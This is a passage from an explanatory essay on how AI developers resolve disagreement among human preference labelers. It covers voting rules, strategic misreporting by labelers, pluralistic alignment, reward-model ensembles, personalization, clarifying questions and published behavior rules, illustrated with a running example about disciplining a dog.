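The proportional rule makes less popular recommendations. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, its recommendation beat a random movie 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both always choose the majority favorite and guarantee every view a share. Giving some people's favorites a turn is appealing for movies, but on the pet question it would mean that 60% of users, chosen at random, get advice on physical discipline and 40% get a refusal. Neither side is likely to accept that as fair.

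In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use information about the user instead of relying on chance. Their method matches the best possible distortion bound for every named group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. The advantage depends on group members wanting similar things. Demographic groups may not help much, since demographic traits predict individual labels poorly. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the worst-case bound can't improve when the available information is unrelated to preferences.

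### Labelers who misreport

All these rules assume that labelers report what they think, but under a Borda count they may have a reason not to. If two of the three blue supporters pretend to like red least, red's count falls from 7 to 5, green's rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. In practice, they would do this by choosing green whenever they saw it next to red. On the pet question, people who want the list would mark the curt refusal as better than the helpful refusal, and the dataset would record a preference that nobody has.

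*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves that a single dishonest labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method. The labeler gains more influence over everything else by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. The paper also shows that labelers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF.

A voting rule is strategyproof if labelers never gain by lying about their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 1% for 100 labelers. The proof uses a classic theorem that strategyproof voting rules either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can produce welfare far below the best possible.

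One method accepts a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately and takes the median, so an extreme report has no more effect than a moderate one on the same side of the median. With enough labels from each person, and some assumptions about the available answers, the gain from lying becomes small. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship is strategyproof, as is a separate vote on each question that counts only which side a person takes, so labelers gain nothing by exaggerating under either rule.

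Kim and colleagues' proportional rule limits manipulation but doesn't rule it out. A group that makes up 20% of the population can't raise its favorite above 60% of the answers by lying. This limit is loose, but in the movie test, groups gained an average of about 6 percentage points from lying under RLHF, 1 point under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 points under a version of the proportional rule.

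Paid labelers probably have little reason to manipulate the ranking, since most don't know which rule the developer uses and never see the result. The risk is greater when a company asks the public for feedback on a political topic, because organized groups would then have a motive and a way to coordinate. Efforts to protect minorities also raise the risk if a group can gain influence by claiming to be badly off.

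### Matching the rule to the source of a split

Averaging works well when a split comes from random mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by their average utility when the variation in how people value them is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. If 20% of labelers flip a coin, a unanimous vote becomes 90–10 and a 60–40 vote becomes 58–42, but the Borda ranking and the majority winners stay the same. A proportional rule would do worse, because an answer that every careful labeler rejects would still get 10% of the votes against its rival, and the system would give it to one user in ten. Averaging doesn't help if the careless labelers share a bias, such as always clicking the longer answer.

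Averaging labels can mislead when labelers have read the prompt differently. Suppose 60% take the database prompt as a request for a simulation and 40% as a request for a description, and users mean it in the same proportions. A majority rule always simulates, which gives 60% of users what they wanted. A proportional rule simulates at random 60% of the time, so it matches the user's meaning only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Even the majority rule fails 40% of users, though labelers would have agreed if they had known what the user meant.

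When values clash, choosing a voting rule is a moral decision. On the three-answer version of the pet question, standard training picks the helpful refusal, while majority labels or a maximal lottery pick the list. A developer could defend the refusal because everyone finds it tolerable, or the list because most people want it. The votes can't determine which reason is better. Protecting the worst-off group doesn't guarantee a fair result either, because the groups include only labelers and leave out the dog.

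Standard training applies the same rule to every pair in the dataset. To average out mistakes, clarify unclear prompts and decide moral disputes deliberately, a developer would have to sort the split labels by cause before combining the votes.

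## Ways to handle a contested pair without declaring a winner

Once a developer knows why labelers split on a pair, they may not need to pick a winner. The system can present several views, give different answers to different users, or ask a question before answering. If the split comes from values, the developer can also settle it with a written rule, so that the outcome no longer depends on who labeled the pair.

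### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a language model could reflect more than one view:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may add restrictions for safety.
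- **Steerable pluralism** means giving the answer that follows from a particular viewpoint, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as people in some chosen population would.

All three are hard to apply to the pet question. An Overton answer would explain that some owners accept a light smack and that others think it is wrong to hurt an animal to train it. The developer would still have to decide whether the answer should also explain how to smack a dog. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, where an answer presents a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as if they had equal support. They suggest stating how much support each view has, which the models of 2024 did badly.

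A steerable system would give the list of methods to a user who accepts smacking and the refusal to one who doesn't. Somebody has to decide which viewpoints users may choose, and broadly defined viewpoints can turn into stereotypes.

A distributional system would share the drawback of a proportional voting rule, because chance would decide which users get the list. Sorensen and colleagues consider it most useful for simulating a population, for example to test a survey. They note that it would repeat harmful views as often as people hold them, and they ask whose distribution a general chatbot should match.

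Overton answers may be the easiest to get from existing systems. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a suggestion that ordinary training already allows for them, since long chatbot answers tend to include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another model to summarize their outputs.

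### Reward models that split the way people do

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models whose votes reproduce the labelers' split. If 60% of people prefer the list, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score the list higher. They call this pairwise calibration, and they measure the error as

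error = average over pairs of (weight of reward models preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

A single reward model that only picks winners has its lowest error on this pair, 0.4² or 0.16, when it picks the list. Two models that rank the answers in opposite orders, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, reduce the error to zero. But the weights stay the same for every prompt, so these two models can only predict splits of 0%, 40%, 60% or 100%. Matching a 75–25 split on another pair requires more models.

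The number of models needed is still fairly small, for the same reason that a poll doesn't have to ask everyone. If you draw k people at random and build one reward model from each person's preferences, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer a given response in the pair. This is never more than 1/(4k), so 25 models keep the typical error to at most 10 percentage points. In practice, though, nobody observes a person's full preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for one prompt with known vote shares, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

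They therefore build an approximate set one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the vote shares instead of majority labels, calculate its prediction errors, train the next model on those errors, and readjust the weights. This requires several votes per pair but no record of who cast them.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models this way on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single winner-picking model could. Improvement tapered off at around six models.

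That test is easy to pass when people disagree a lot. Two reward models that always prefer opposite answers, each given half the weight, predict an even split on every pair. If a share p of labelers choose the more popular answer, this prediction has an error of (p − 0.5)², while the best single model has an error of (1 − p)². Averaged over a dataset, the even-split prediction has the lower error whenever p averages less than 75%. Since p averages 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, two models that had learned nothing about the answers would pass the test on both. The result is more impressive for a set of Reddit summaries, where p averages 84%, but that set has only 3,217 pairs. In the remaining dataset, the votes came from AI models. A harder test would compare the method with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's probabilities, which can also express a 60–40 split.

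The reward models needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose the pet and necklace pairs both split evenly. One model could prefer the refusal and the short necklace answer while the other prefers the list and the long answer. Or one could prefer the refusal and the long answer while the other prefers the list and the short answer. Both versions fit the votes perfectly. The method also reproduces splits that come from guesses or misreadings, since it uses only the vote shares.

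Some of the reward models might have extreme preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such models without losing much calibration, but the guarantee covers only models that disagree with people more than twice as often as the best possible model does. On pairs like MultiPref's, the best possible model would disagree with a random labeler about 37% of the time, so the guarantee would cover only models that disagree more than about 74% of the time. Even a model that always sided with the minority would disagree only about 63% of the time, so the guarantee doesn't cover any model on these pairs.

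On highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population, though refusing too much makes a system less useful and an apparently neutral answer can hide a biased framing.

### Personalization

Personalization fits a system to one user's preferences. It suits the necklace question, where a fixed default would disappoint about half of users. How much it helps depends on how consistently each person chooses. In the invented figures for that pair, people asked twice chose differently 30% of the time, so a system that repeated a user's last choice would match the next one 70% of the time.

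The pet question is different because the dog also bears the consequences. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Users can ask Claude for profanity or harsh feedback, for example, but when a request could cause harm, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh values that include animal welfare.

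Personalization can also reinforce a user's existing views. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward models small partly so that no user gets a system fitted exactly to their opinions.

OpenAI handles the problem by treating style and viewpoint differently in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may infer a preferred tone or style from context, but only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. Users who want a different factual stance must therefore ask for it, so they can see the change. This distinction seems sensible, because a wrong guess about length wastes some reading time, while a guess about a user's politics could slant answers for months without the user noticing.

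In October 2026, OpenAI expanded its guidance on using conversations and memories. According to the commentator Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), models should use what they know about a user without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request.

### Asking the user

On the database prompt, the system can ask the user what they want. Whether it should depends on how likely each reading is and how bad a wrong guess would be. Suppose a wrong guess wastes ten minutes and a question takes one. If users mean a simulation 60% of the time, always simulating wastes four minutes on average, so asking is better. If they mean it 95% of the time, always simulating wastes only half a minute on average, so guessing is better.

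The system can sometimes cover both readings instead of choosing one. For example, it could start simulating the server and add a sentence offering a description. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec recommends addressing all the possible readings where it can be done and asking for clarification when needed.

Ordinary preference data probably undervalues clarifying questions. A labeler who compares two single replies sees the interruption but not the better answer that would follow it. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested had the same bias, and others may too. Developers could correct for this by having labelers compare whole conversations, including the user's reply and the final answer.

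Asking the user what he meant by "discipline" would resolve only part of the pet dispute. Some labelers in the worked example had painless methods in mind, and his answer would remove that misunderstanding. But if he replies that he wants to smack his dog, people will still disagree about what the assistant should do.

### Public input on written rules

When people still disagree after a comparison has been clarified, the developer can decide how the system should behave and write the decision down. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to involve the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts for which the best behavior might be subjective, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model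 Spec.

The model's judgments matched participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The mismatches were mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret as public approval of the Spec. Earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model applied the text, as OpenAI acknowledges. Disagreement among participants also limits the figure. On a pair that splits 60–40, even a rule written to please the majority would agree with only 60% of participants. A gap on political content could therefore mean that the Spec differs from most people's views, or that people are divided and no single rule could do much better.

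Researchers and an AI model turned the largest gaps into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content but did not adopt a proposal on tailored political content. OpenAI explains that rankings of individual answers don't capture risks such as large-scale targeted persuasion. It did not check the final proposals with participants.

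For contested pairs, a bigger limitation is that OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. An earlier project had the same gap. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained a model on the principles with broad support and left out proposals that divided people, such as putting the common good ahead of individual rights.

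### Equal approval from each side

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a test for questions that divide people. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a debate and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective, even if it includes others too. Among answers that the same percentage of each side approves of, the best is the one with the highest percentage. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval".

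Here is how it might work on the pet question, with invented figures:

| Answer | Approval among people who accept smacking | Approval among people who object |
|---|---|---|
| List of methods | 90% | 10% |
| Refusal | 15% | 85% |
| Account of both views | 70% | 70% |
| Revised account of both views | 85% | 75% |

Both accounts do far better than the original answers. But a literal requirement of equal percentages favors the first account, even though more people on each side think the revised one is fair. Choosing the answer with the highest approval from its least satisfied side would avoid this.

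Equal approval allows an answer to persuade people, provided each side considers it fair. Stray rejects the simpler idea that a neutral system should never change anyone's mind, because a system trained for that would hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep people's opinions where they are.

The test works less well when users want help with an action. People on both sides might agree that an answer describes their views fairly and still disagree about whether it should include instructions for smacking a dog. The test also requires someone to decide which sides to survey.

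*Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Anthropic's own score for its model. That score shouldn't be read as 94% approval from each side, because developers' neutrality scores may measure something else.

### What the 2026 rules say about contested questions

Anthropic's constitution comes close to Overton pluralism on political and social topics. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and avoid volunteering political opinions. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives, and it should make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. Anthropic tells Claude not to give "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" to avoid controversy. Businesses that build on Claude can turn off the default of balanced information, for example in a debate-practice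 app.

OpenAI makes objectivity a default that users can explicitly override. It argues that more intelligent models will still need written rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade off competing values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the rules around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. A model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't replace the user's judgment with its own.

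Applying either approach to the pet question takes further judgment. Anthropic lists animal welfare alongside personal autonomy and access to information, in no particular order. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and says the model should help without demanding an ethical justification. That example might favor answering a lawful question about dog training, although a dog can't choose its training the way an adult can choose whether to smoke. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new Spec have obvious answers and don't teach what to do in difficult cases.

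Other major developers had published much less by late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification for the main models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### Who writes the rules

Written rules may just replace the question of who labels with the question of who writes the rules. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, objects that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changing its document or who must approve the changes. Rule-writers also have more influence than labelers, because a rule about animals can affect every answer on the subject, while a labeler who judges 50 pairs affects 50 labels.

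The main reply is that people can read a rule and argue against it. OpenAI says that publishing its rules helps people tell whether a behavior is intended or a mistake, and forces the company to make any change explicit. A critic who dislikes a rule on smacking dogs can quote it. To find the same bias in 40,000 labels, the critic would need access to the data, and even then might not learn why people voted as they did.

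This reply is convincing only if outsiders can understand and influence the rules. Yuval Shany, quoted in University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that if Anthropic considers its constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have written a more suitable version. Consulting the public also requires deciding who that is. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, points out that users aren't the whole population, and that studies typically pay participants no more than $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states.

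Rules don't eliminate labelers' influence either, because somebody has to apply them. OpenAI notes that its rankings depend on which AI model reads the Spec, and that people could interpret a sentence about fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" in many ways. Publishing a rule doesn't by itself make the decision fair, but it still seems better than an unexamined vote, because critics can see the decision and ask for a different one.

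### Matching the remedy to the source

The source of a split determines which remedy makes sense:

| Source | Remedy | What goes wrong if the source is really something else |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes or guesses | Discard the labels or average many of them | A minority's values disappear from the data |
| Unclear prompt | Ask the user or cover both readings | The user answers and the dispute remains |
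| Unclear labeling instruction | Rewrite it and collect new labels | The new wording settles a value dispute without anyone noticing |
| Taste | Personalize | Someone other than the user bears the cost |
| Two equally acceptable answers | Record a tie and allow either | The system treats a serious dispute as unimportant |
| Values | Decide openly in a written rule | Developers make policy about bullet points |

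Discarding a contested pair doesn't make the system neutral. Users will still ask how to discipline a pet, and the answer will depend on what the model learned from other pairs, perhaps a general tendency to comply. A developer who removes value disputes from the training data still has to decide how the system should respond to them.

Many splits have more than one source, so a developer may need several remedies in turn. On the pet pair, the developer would first set aside labelers who answer at random, then clarify what "discipline" means. The disagreements over how to treat dogs and over what an assistant should do would remain. The developer could adopt a rule that the system should describe painless methods and decline to explain smacking, or that it should answer lawful questions and mention the objections. The developer could publish the rule with the vote and the minority's reasons.

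Labelers would then judge which answer follows the rule instead of which one they prefer. People who accept smacking and people who object to it should usually agree on that, even if half of them dislike the rule. If the two groups still disagree with each other, the rule is too vague, and what the system learns still depends on who does the labeling.
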